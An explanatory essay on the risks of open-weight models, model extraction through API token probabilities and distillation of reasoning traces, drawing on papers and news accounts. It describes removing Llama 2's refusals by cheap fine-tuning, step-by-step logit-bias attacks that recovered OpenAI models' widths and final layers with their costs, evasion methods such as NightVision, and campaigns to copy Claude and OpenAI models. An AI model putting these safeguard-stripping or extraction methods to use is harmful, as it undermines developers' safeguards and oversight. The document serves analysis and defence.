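The comparison with open-source software depends on the assumption that somebody can fix a flaw once people find it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined this assumption after the dispute over GPT-2. OpenAI had called its gradual release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics also drew on that field. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. One critic contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay of about a month that is common for software flaws.

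Shevlane and Dafoe explain that publishing software flaws often improves security because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches many users automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw without help, so they gain less from publication. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, but he could suggest no simple, completely effective remedy except giving up master keys. Research that helps people make viruses is another example, since scientists can't develop vaccines against some viruses.

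Shevlane and Dafoe were concerned with the misuse of published AI research, but two of their questions apply equally well to flaws inside a model. They ask whether a superficial change can remove the weakness, and whether one party can impose the solution or many people have to act. A programmer can often find and correct the faulty lines of code, but a language model's compliance with a jailbreak comes from billions of weights, and training the model to refuse one version of a request may leave other versions working. The repair is also hard to check because nobody can try every possible prompt. And once the weights are public, the developer can't make attackers install the repaired version.

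This reply is strong against the claim that openness lets people repair the model, but weaker against the claim that defenders can use an open model to repair other things. When they use it to find flaws in ordinary software, patches still work, and only users who are slow or careless about installing them remain exposed. The signatories' case is therefore stronger on cyberattacks than on dangers that have no quick remedy.

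Shevlane and Dafoe also note that a publication most helps people who have enough skill to use its findings but not enough to have discovered them independently. A state laboratory that can train its own model gains little from someone else's weights, as does a person who can't run a model. The danger comes mainly from people between these two levels of skill, and their number grows as models become easier to use.

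### The case for withholding

In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 was the strongest open-weight model. Researchers in an AI safety training programme removed almost all its refusals by fine-tuning it for less than $200. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, they argue that because release is irreversible, a safe open model has to withstand every attack anyone will ever invent. They advise developers that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution."

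Suppose a safeguard on an openly released model survives every known attack, but each year there is a 20% chance, an invented figure, that somebody finds a way to defeat it. The chance that it lasts five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even a perfect test on the day of release would not improve those odds, because it could cover only methods that already existed. The provider of a hosted model faces the same yearly chance but can respond to each new attack, so its safeguard has to last only until the next repair.

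The argument is less worrying if the model becomes less dangerous with age. After five years, attackers may have better models, and defenders may have fixed the flaws that the old one could find. But a model that can explain how to make a pathogen may still be just as dangerous, unless somebody has developed a defence.

The Llama 2 researchers also conceded that public weights make some kinds of safety research possible, although they thought the harm of future releases would outweigh this benefit. They judged the marginal risk of a leak of their own altered model to be small, because other people had already published versions of Llama 2 that complied with most harmful requests. They still kept the altered model's weights private.

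Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter in a post Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He writes that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the likely misusers. His greatest concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. In his view, that danger does not depend on whether they publish the weights.

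Amodei's second concern is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that have goals their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may increase these risks because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. He agrees with the signatories about access, customers' control and, for some uses, competition. But he rejects their claims that open weights always make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access always helps defenders more than attackers, and he considers the opposite at least as likely.

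Biology is his main example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a virus that could cause a pandemic. He argues that producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for covid-19 vaccines.

Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He does not conclude that developers should always withhold weights, and thinks whether open models are more dangerous should be judged by the test results. To be effective, the tests would have to be global and include China, which he thinks might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

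Critics see a commercial motive. PPC Land reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei's proposal seems poorly suited to eliminating them, because it would apply to Anthropic's own models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. It could still burden open developers more if models can fail the tests because they could be fine-tuned.

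The Llama 2 researchers' objection also applies to his proposal. If testers can't foresee later attacks, a model could pass every test and become dangerous afterwards. Testing with malicious fine-tuning partly addresses this, because if a model shows little dangerous ability without its safeguards, the safeguards don't need to last. But someone may later find a better way to train the model or give it better tools, so the developer still needs some margin for error.

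### How much time withholding buys

Competitors can train on the answers a company's model gives to customers, even if the company withholds the weights. In a footnote that PPC Land describes, Amodei admits that copiers use large numbers of fake accounts and that Anthropic can often identify the accounts involved only after they have copied a great deal. He thinks such copying can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading American models, though not level with them.

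Leading open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about four months in May 2026. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Hedlin argues that if the United States abandoned open weights, Chinese models would spread instead, and malicious users could download those. He wants the government to pay American developers for open models that meet performance and safety standards. His article is an opinion piece, but if the estimate he cites is right, developers will find it very hard to keep an ability secret for long.

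However, if distillation helps open developers keep up, better defences against it might lengthen the delay. The gap is also an average, so open developers may take longer to match some dangerous abilities.

A delay of a few months helps when defenders can use the time. Software makers can write and distribute many patches in four months, especially if the developer gives them early access to the model. The same delay helps much less against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for. If one developer withholds a model with dangerous biological abilities and another publishes an equally capable one four months later, the first has achieved very little. Withholding protects people from biological threats only if almost every capable developer does it, which is why Amodei wants worldwide testing.

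Developers can excuse a release by arguing that someone else will publish a similar model next month, so publishing now adds almost nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument when deciding whether to publish, because every group could reason this way and together they would publish something each would have preferred to withhold. They suggest asking "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is the right question for a government, or for companies that can make an agreement. A single company with no influence over its rivals would find it harder to act on.

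Their suggestion also changes the marginal-risk calculation. In the example with 100 would-be attackers, the new model adds 3 successful attacks to the 20 that would happen anyway. If the baseline includes an equally capable model that a rival is about to publish, the added risk falls to almost zero, although the same 23 attacks take place. People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether a release is dangerous because they chose different baselines.

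### Three questions that divide the two sides

Much of the dispute depends on how much each disclosure adds to what an attacker can already do. The signatories expect defenders to gain more than attackers, while Amodei doubts that this holds in biology. Neither the letter nor his reply contains measurements that would settle the matter. Disclosing token probabilities, reasoning traces or weights gives attackers very different abilities, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the others.

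The choice between release and withholding also depends on whether tests before release predict the attacks that people develop later. If testers who fine-tune a model for harm can achieve roughly what outsiders achieve a year later, developers can publish many models with reasonable confidence, and the Llama 2 researchers' argument is much weaker. If outsiders regularly do far better, a good test result is little evidence that a model is safe to release, and developers have more reason to withhold the weights.

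A company may skip even an accurate test to save money if other people would bear most of the losses. Amodei would make testing compulsory for the most capable models. The signatories praise red-teaming and ask the government to invest in evaluation tools, but they don't ask it to require any test before release.

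## What token probabilities reveal about a model

Users want token probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence. A model calculates these probabilities from its weights, so someone who collects enough of them can sometimes work out some of the weights.

### Solving for a small model's parameters

Researchers first showed this with models far simpler than language models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied online services from Amazon, Google and others that trained small predictive models for customers and then answered queries to them. One common type of model was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and turns the total into a probability. With two inputs, the formula is

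p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)))

Computing ln(p / (1 − p)) reverses the last step and recovers the total inside the brackets. Each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and the constant. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 independent queries are enough to find them.

Suppose a lender's secret model predicts repayment from income and debt, both measured relative to the average applicant. A customer sends three made-up applications.

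| Income, x₁ | Debt, x₂ | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The constant is 0.5 and the weights are 2 and −1. The customer now has the entire model and no longer needs to pay for queries. If the lender had returned only "accept" or "reject", the answers to the same three queries would have fitted countless models. The customer would have had to search for the boundary between the two answers. Even then, they couldn't have told this model from one with weights of 4 and −2 and a constant of 1, which makes the same decisions.

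Tramèr and colleagues tested this attack on logistic regressions they had trained themselves as stand-ins for real targets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. For logistic regression, the number of queries depends only on the number of input features, so a model trained at great expense on millions of records takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a few hundred records with the same features. Withholding the probabilities made copying harder, but the researchers could still build copies that matched the original more than 99% of the time, using up to 100 times as many queries.

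### The last layer of a language model

Nobody can solve for all the weights of a large language model in this way, because there are billions of them and many of the steps between input and output aren't linear. The last step, however, is linear. By the time the model scores the next token, it has reduced the text so far to a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The length d is the model's width. The software multiplies h by a table of weights, W, which has one row of d weights for every token in the vocabulary:

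z = W h

The result, z, is the list of logits. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. Meta's early LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192. Each model computes its 32,000 logits from only a few thousand numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

In this invented model, the vocabulary has five tokens and the width is 2.

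| Token | Row of W | Logits for prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Logits for prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Logits for prompt 3, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | −4 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the third set is the second minus the first. Every further prompt will also give a mixture of the first two sets. The rank is the largest number of sets that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here it stays at 2 however many prompts the outsider tries, which reveals the model's width. For a real model of width d, the outsider needs slightly more than d prompts.

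The outsider can also predict logits without seeing them. If a new prompt gives A a logit of 4 and B a logit of 3, the prompt's logits must be the sum of the first two sets, so C, D and E have logits of 7, 5 and 2.

The outsider can also use the same data to recover W up to a linear transformation. The first two sets of logits, placed side by side, equal W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table of the hidden vectors. The outsider can therefore tell that C's row is the sum of A's and B's, but not what the numbers in any row are. More queries wouldn't help, because doubling every weight in W and halving every hidden vector would leave all the logits unchanged.

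Computers round their results, so real sets of logits are never exact mixtures of one another. Researchers instead calculate singular values, which measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction, and estimate the model's width from the point where these values fall sharply towards zero. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this method on six open models of known width. Five of their estimates were off by at most one. For the sixth model, GPT-2 Small, they found a width of 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model barely uses the other 11 directions.

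### Extracting a layer from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned every logit. OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's logit before the probabilities are calculated. Programmers use this setting to ban words or steer a model's output.

The two features together exposed every logit. In the earlier example, "The kettle is" gave "boiling" a logit of 5, "empty" 3 and "broken" 1. If a service lists only the top two tokens, "broken" is left out. If a customer adds 10 to its logit, raising it to 11, the service lists "broken" and "boiling", with log probabilities that differ by 6. Subtracting 10 from 6 gives −4, the original logit of "broken" minus that of "boiling". With five tokens listed, a customer could measure four new tokens per query,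 using the fifth as the reference point. A full set of logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 would take 25,000 queries, but finding the width alone takes only slightly more than d logits per prompt.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used this method on five of its models that were available in January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
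| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Recovered for $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Recovered for $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted; estimated cost $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | Not attempted; estimated cost $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | Not attempted; estimated cost $8,000 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The recovered layers were almost identical to the real ones after allowing for the unknown transformation. The researchers also worked out which of two common designs ada and babbage used for the step just before the last layer. They then deleted the data they had taken.

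*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes the same weakness, which the three researchers discovered independently. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and errors in the data could only have raised the count.

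That guess is less certain than the measurement behind it. The width of babbage-002 isn't a power of two, and neither are two of the four LLaMA widths. A width of 4,608, which is 36 × 128, would fit the measurement even if the data contained no errors. Finlayson and colleagues' measurement, made without OpenAI's help, does show that the width was at most about 4,650.

### How much one layer is worth

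In the smallest LLaMA model, W contains 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model's 7 billion. In the 65-billion-parameter version, W holds only 0.4% of the weights. The layers that turn a prompt into a hidden vector do nearly all the computation, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to those layers. They also acknowledged that learning the last layer seemed to have no immediate practical consequences.

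The width is useful to a competitor because it gives a rough idea of a model's size, and therefore of what the model costs to run. Finlayson and colleagues reasoned that if gpt-3.5-turbo was 4,096 wide, it probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token, like other models of that width. Its total parameter count could be much larger if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

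Finlayson and colleagues thought providers had no need to change their services, and recommended that customers use the weakness to check on them. Each model's possible logits occupy their own d-dimensional space, which identifies the model like a signature. A customer could use this signature to detect that a provider had quietly replaced a model. The developer of an open model could use it to catch a company selling access to the model in breach of its licence, unless the company had fine-tuned the model slightly to hide this.

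Once someone has mapped a model's space, which costs several hundred dollars for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they need only about 800 queries instead of 25,000 to get all the probabilities for a new prompt. They can use these probabilities in other attacks, such as recovering the hidden instructions a company adds before each customer's message. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) considers an attacker who recovers hidden prompts from the log probabilities of only d tokens at each step.

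Probabilities can also reveal details of an input that the user didn't ask the model about. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained small classifiers to guess such details from a model's top logits. They did better than chance even with the top 20 logits and as few as 100 training examples. This reveals less than recovering a whole prompt, but it doesn't require knowing the model's width or weights.

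### What services show now

OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers had suggested removing the logit bias, refusing requests that combined it with log probabilities, limiting how often customers could use it, or adding noise to the logits. They had also shown that a provider could mislead attackers by making a model look wider than it was.

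OpenAI appears to have relied, at least at first, on making attacks more expensive. In 2025 *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* reported that its service still offered a logit bias and the log probability of the most likely token. An attacker can still measure other tokens' logits, though slowly, by raising a token's bias until the model chooses that token. The bias required shows how far the token's logit was below the top token's. Carlini and colleagues estimated that their best method of this kind, which uses no log probabilities, takes about 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log probabilities are available too.

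More recent accounts disagree about what services normally return. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that services typically return log probabilities for the top 5 or 20 tokens. Two months later, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) said that most commercial providers return only the log probability of the token the model produced, and no longer accept a logit bias. Each description may be right about some services. Without a logit bias, the 2024 attacks no longer work as their inventors described them, whichever of these log probabilities a service returns.

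Ellis and colleagues then showed that an attacker can run the rank calculation even against the stricter kind of service. Their method, NightVision, sends prompts made of unlikely mixtures of characters, such as emoji, Braille and Arabic, and sets the model to choose its next token as randomly as the service allows. The model then produces a wide variety of tokens, each with its log probability. After enough repetition, the same large set of tokens has appeared in response to every prompt, and the attacker can use that set for the calculation. NightVision also estimates the number of layers and the total number of parameters from the time the service takes to produce its first token, which is difficult to hide.

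The results were much less accurate than in 2024. On 32 open models, the estimated width was wrong by 23% on average and exactly right for only four. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and total size were off by around 53%, even when the attacker had an accurate width. The attack needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost over $200,000, for less precise information than Carlini and colleagues got from OpenAI's models for between $1 and $800. The restrictions have therefore worked well against this kind of extraction, though they haven't made it impossible.

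Hiding every probability wouldn't keep a model's size entirely secret. Ellis and colleagues describe work by Li (2026), who estimates the number of parameters from the text of the answers alone. Li asks about obscure facts that a model can know only by memorising them, then compares the model's score with those of open models of known size.

### A test that would have found the leak

OpenAI could have discovered the 2024 leak before it offered both features to customers. A developer knows its model's width, so its testers can send slightly more than that number of prompts through the public interface, collect logits using every setting available to customers, and calculate the singular values. If these drop sharply at the true width, the interface reveals it. For ada, the procedure cost outsiders a dollar. At that price, the test is worth running even for a weakness that does little harm.

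Testers might not have thought to check whether a layer could be extracted, because nobody had done this to a commercial language model before. But the main ideas were public. Tramèr and colleagues had used probabilities to solve for parameters in 2016, and researchers had known since 2018 that a language model's logits occupy a small part of the possible space. OpenAI had also already recognised that some settings are riskier in combination. In 2023 it stopped customers from requesting log probabilities together with a copy of their prompt, but left each available separately.

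Finding the problem earlier would also have been better for customers. Carlini and colleagues point out that a list of banned tokens would serve some of the purposes of a logit bias without allowing their attack. Offering such a list from the start is easier than taking away a logit bias after customers have written software that depends on it.

A rank test finds only one kind of leak. An interface without a logit bias would pass the version described here, but NightVision could still estimate the model's width from repeated samples and its size from response times. Testers therefore have to revise the test as new attacks appear. Current tests of hosted models cover much more than rank.

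### What a student learns from probabilities

Knowing a model's width is of limited use to someone who wants to copy its abilities. Token probabilities are more useful because the copier can train another model on them. If a copier asks a model to complete "The kettle is" and gets only one word back, that word will be "boiling" about 87% of the time. The copier would need to ask about 1,000 times to estimate the 11.7% chance of "empty" to within roughly one percentage point. A service that returns the full probabilities gives the exact figure in one query.

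The same difference appears in training. A student model that learns from single sampled words is usually pushed towards "boiling" and occasionally towards "empty" or "broken". Over a very large number of samples, these pushes average to the one it would get from the full probabilities, but any small batch is noisy. *ADS-C*, a 2026 paper by Ullah and Khojasteh, makes this comparison between language models that return only a sampled token and image classifiers that return every probability.

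Probabilities also show how a teacher model ranks the wrong answers. If the teacher rates a photograph as 80% likely to show a husky, 15% a wolf and almost 0% a lorry, a student model learns from that one picture that huskies look more like wolves than lorries. Researchers call this information dark knowledge, and the label "husky" doesn't contain it.

A provider can try to distort this information instead of hiding it. The defence that Ullah and Khojasteh propose changes the probabilities of the less likely answers to mislead a student model, but never changes the top answer. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, it made students 17.4 percentage points less accurate. Some did worse than students trained on the top answers alone. The paper reports no loss to users, but it checks only whether the top answer stays the same. Users who rely on the probabilities to judge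 the model's confidence would get distorted figures, and a copier who suspected the defence could train on the top answers instead.

Hiding token probabilities does not necessarily prevent copying. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then measured how much of that improvement a student model could acquire through different kinds of access to the fine-tuned model.

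| What the student learned from | Share of the teacher's improvement recovered |
|---|---|
| Scores for the top few tokens | 12% |
| Scores for every token | 56% |
| Solutions written by the teacher | 96% |

The first two students received the teacher's scores only for the tokens of given texts, while the third received the teacher's step-by-step working. The student that received every score learned to match the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly on those texts, but it recovered only a little over half of the improvement. Each score contains more information than a single word, but a worked solution shows how to get from a question to its answer.

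The evidence comes from one very small model and mostly concerns one subject, although the students that learned from written answers also did best on programming tasks. A copier can also collect both written solutions and their probabilities if a service provides them.

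## What a rival gains from a model's answers and reasoning traces

Services now return few token probabilities, so a company that wants to copy a hosted model usually has to work from text. Providers sell most of that text to every customer and hide only the reasoning trace. How much this hinders copying depends on how much a student model learns from the trace beyond what it learns from the answer.

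### Training a student on text

The copier begins by collecting questions, which largely determine what the student model will be good at. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, OpenThoughts, a project that builds public training data for reasoning models, chose collections of questions, mixed and filtered them, sampled reasoning traces from a teacher model and filtered the results. The project tested these steps, including whether extra cleaning improved the data.

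The copier then sends the questions to the teacher, often several times each. If the teacher solves a certain kind of maths problem 60% of the time, the chance of at least one correct solution in four attempts is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. A program can check maths against known answers and run code against tests, so the copier can discard the failures and train on solutions that are better than the teacher's typical attempt. Essays and legal advice are harder to filter because no program can check whether they are right.

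Finally, the copier trains the student to predict the saved text one token at a time. For a question x and a saved reply made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the training program reduces this quantity:

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The student's loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives three of the teacher's tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, its losses are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, so the least probable token contributes most to the total. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the student to reduce this loss, which requires neither the teacher's weights nor its probabilities.

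Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents that describe such work. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* recounts one example from 2024, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with GPT-4o mini to make 10,750 bilingual examples, then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is economically attractive because a team pays once for the answer to a hard problem and can train on it repeatedly.

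A rival can also use a strong model without imitating its text. *Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists uses such as removing errors from training data and grading a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. When the strong model only grades, the student writes its own answers, and training reinforces the ones that score well. Hiding reasoning traces can't prevent this, because a grade is an ordinary final answer.

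### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

A model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, so it can do only a little on a hard question if it has to answer immediately. Writing intermediate steps lets it do more and build each step on the previous one.

The answer to "How many minutes are there in three weeks?" is 30,240. A trace might also show that three weeks are 21 days, that 21 days are 504 hours, and that 504 hours are 30,240 minutes. A student model trained only on the answer may memorise it, while one trained on the trace can use the same multiplications for five weeks. If the model trained on the trace gets each of the three steps right 90% of the time, it will reach the right answer about 73% of the time, even if it could rarely guess the number directly.

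The failed attempts in a trace are also useful to a rival, because a student model trained only on polished answers gets few examples of how to recover from a mistake. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation from traces among the most urgent threats of this kind.

However, the rival may not need the exact trace. A good answer often repeats the main steps, and the rival can ask a model to fill in the rest. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek prompted Claude models to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This reasoning may differ from how Claude reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from a plausible route to the right answer.

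### Early results from 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to teach smaller models. According to the newsletter The Sequence (2026), DeepSeek generated around 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on them. It used no reinforcement learning at this stage. This was ordinary distillation because DeepSeek owned the teacher model.

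DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason. The version trained only with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, while the version distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. For a model of that size, learning from a stronger model's reasoning traces worked much better than learning to reason by trial and error.

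Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that a student model might need few reasoning traces. They collected about 59,000 questions, with traces from one of Google's Gemini models, then chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 advanced chips.

| What the student trained on | AIME 2024 problems solved, out of 30 |
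|---|---|
| Nothing further | 8 |
| 1,000 examples chosen at random | 11 |
| 1,000 carefully selected examples | 15 |
| All 59,000 examples | 16 |

With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two could be chance. But the student nearly doubled its score with the selected examples, and using 59 times as much data added almost nothing more.

A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student had already learned to reason from the enormous amount of text it was originally trained on, and that the traces brought this ability out. If so, a rival gains a lot from a few traces if its own model is strong, and less if it is weak. The number of replies a rival collected is then a poor guide to what it gained.

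A developer can also build a reasoning model without traces. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning with no earlier exposure to reasoning traces. This took runs of thousands of steps. Distillation is therefore mainly a way to save time and computing power.

Training a student model on another model's answers can make it worse. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* describes students trained on other models' replies to general chat questions and then tested on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks, including mathematics and general knowledge. Their performance often fell. They had picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning, and a little training in their original style restored most of what they had lost. A rival serious about copying a model would choose more relevant questions, but would still have to check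 that the student had improved.

### OpenAI's experiment with cyber skills

These results come mostly from mathematics, but in November 2026 OpenAI described an internal study of how much exact reasoning traces add to a student's cyber capabilities. OpenAI started every training run from the same pretrained student. In one version, the student learned from what users normally see: final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions. In the other, it had the teacher's exact traces.

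The teacher worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to OKdiario. OpenAI fine-tuned the students on this work and tested them on cybersecurity benchmarks before and after further reinforcement learning. It also varied the inference budget, the amount of computing a model may use while answering.

After the first stage, the student with exact traces usually did better. After reinforcement learning, it was ahead only at the largest inference budget OpenAI tested, while the student that had learned from visible material did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage of exact traces "persisted at higher inference budgets", which is consistent with this result but omits the reversal at lower ones.

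OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. That is reasonable if the most important attackers can afford a lot of computing. Someone looking for a valuable flaw in widely used software might let a model work for days, and computing tends to get cheaper. A model trained on exact traces may also learn long methods that help only when it can work long enough to use them, though this is a guess.

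The same results suggest that a rival that follows distillation with reinforcement learning can get much of the benefit from material that any customer can buy. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its hidden traces are worth protecting, so a result that partly undermines that claim is more believable than a clear success would have been. However, the press accounts give only the direction of each difference, not its size. A lead at only one budget could also be chance if OpenAI made few runs.

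The comparison also leaves out a student with no teacher, so it shows what exact traces add to visible text but not how much of either student's skill came from distillation. A score on cyber tasks does not show whether the student lost the teacher's refusals, which is the other half of OpenAI's safety argument.

Independent researchers Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar result two months earlier in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that people usually test defences immediately after distillation, which is too early because a real copier would keep training. They found that after reinforcement learning, data easily available from current services improved a student model's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. They conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough for the copier to reconstruct an approximate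 trace.

The two studies' results differ at the largest budgets, where OpenAI still found an advantage for exact traces. Both show that a developer can't judge the value of a leak by fine-tuning a student once and measuring the result. The developer also has to train the student further with reinforcement learning and test it at several inference budgets, as a capable rival would.

### What the accused companies collected

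In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies bought it from proxy services. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with unrelated ones from other customers.

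Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and similar clues. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic has read its records correctly, that shift is hard to explain as ordinary use. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic's post describes the evidence without reproducing it.

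Most of this collecting was of ordinary replies about coding, tool use and similar tasks. Anthropic reports that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces only in a later phase. In June it accused Alibaba of distillation too, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*

Other American companies made similar accusations. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* says Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Gemini. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to the legal website Just Security.

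In its most detailed accusation, on 30 September 2026, OpenAI said that attempts to extract hidden reasoning began on 1 July and reached 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI found related prompts from more than 15,000 users and had fully stopped the activity by 28 July. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but didn't know whether everyone involved belonged to one operation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

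In another accusation that month, Anthropic said Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were talking to Moonshot's model, Kimi, according to Хакер's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026), a Russian report. Passing off Claude's answers as Kimi's is deceptive, but it is distillation only if Moonshot trains on them, which Anthropic says it did with some of the conversations.

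These counts measure different things.

| Accuser | Accused | Count | What the count shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges | Use of Claude, but not how much of it reached a training run |
| Google, February | Unnamed | Over 100,000 requests | Requests in one campaign |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests | Customer requests passed to Claude, only some of them allegedly saved for training |
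| OpenAI, September | People associated with Moonshot, perhaps others | 16,000 requests in two days | Attempts to extract hidden reasoning |

Tom's Hardware reports that the attempts OpenAI reported were "not necessarily successful", and OpenAI gave no success rate. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, so the surge in requests eight days later can't have helped train that version. The smaller number of requests in early July could have contributed, and the later ones could have been for Kimi's next version.

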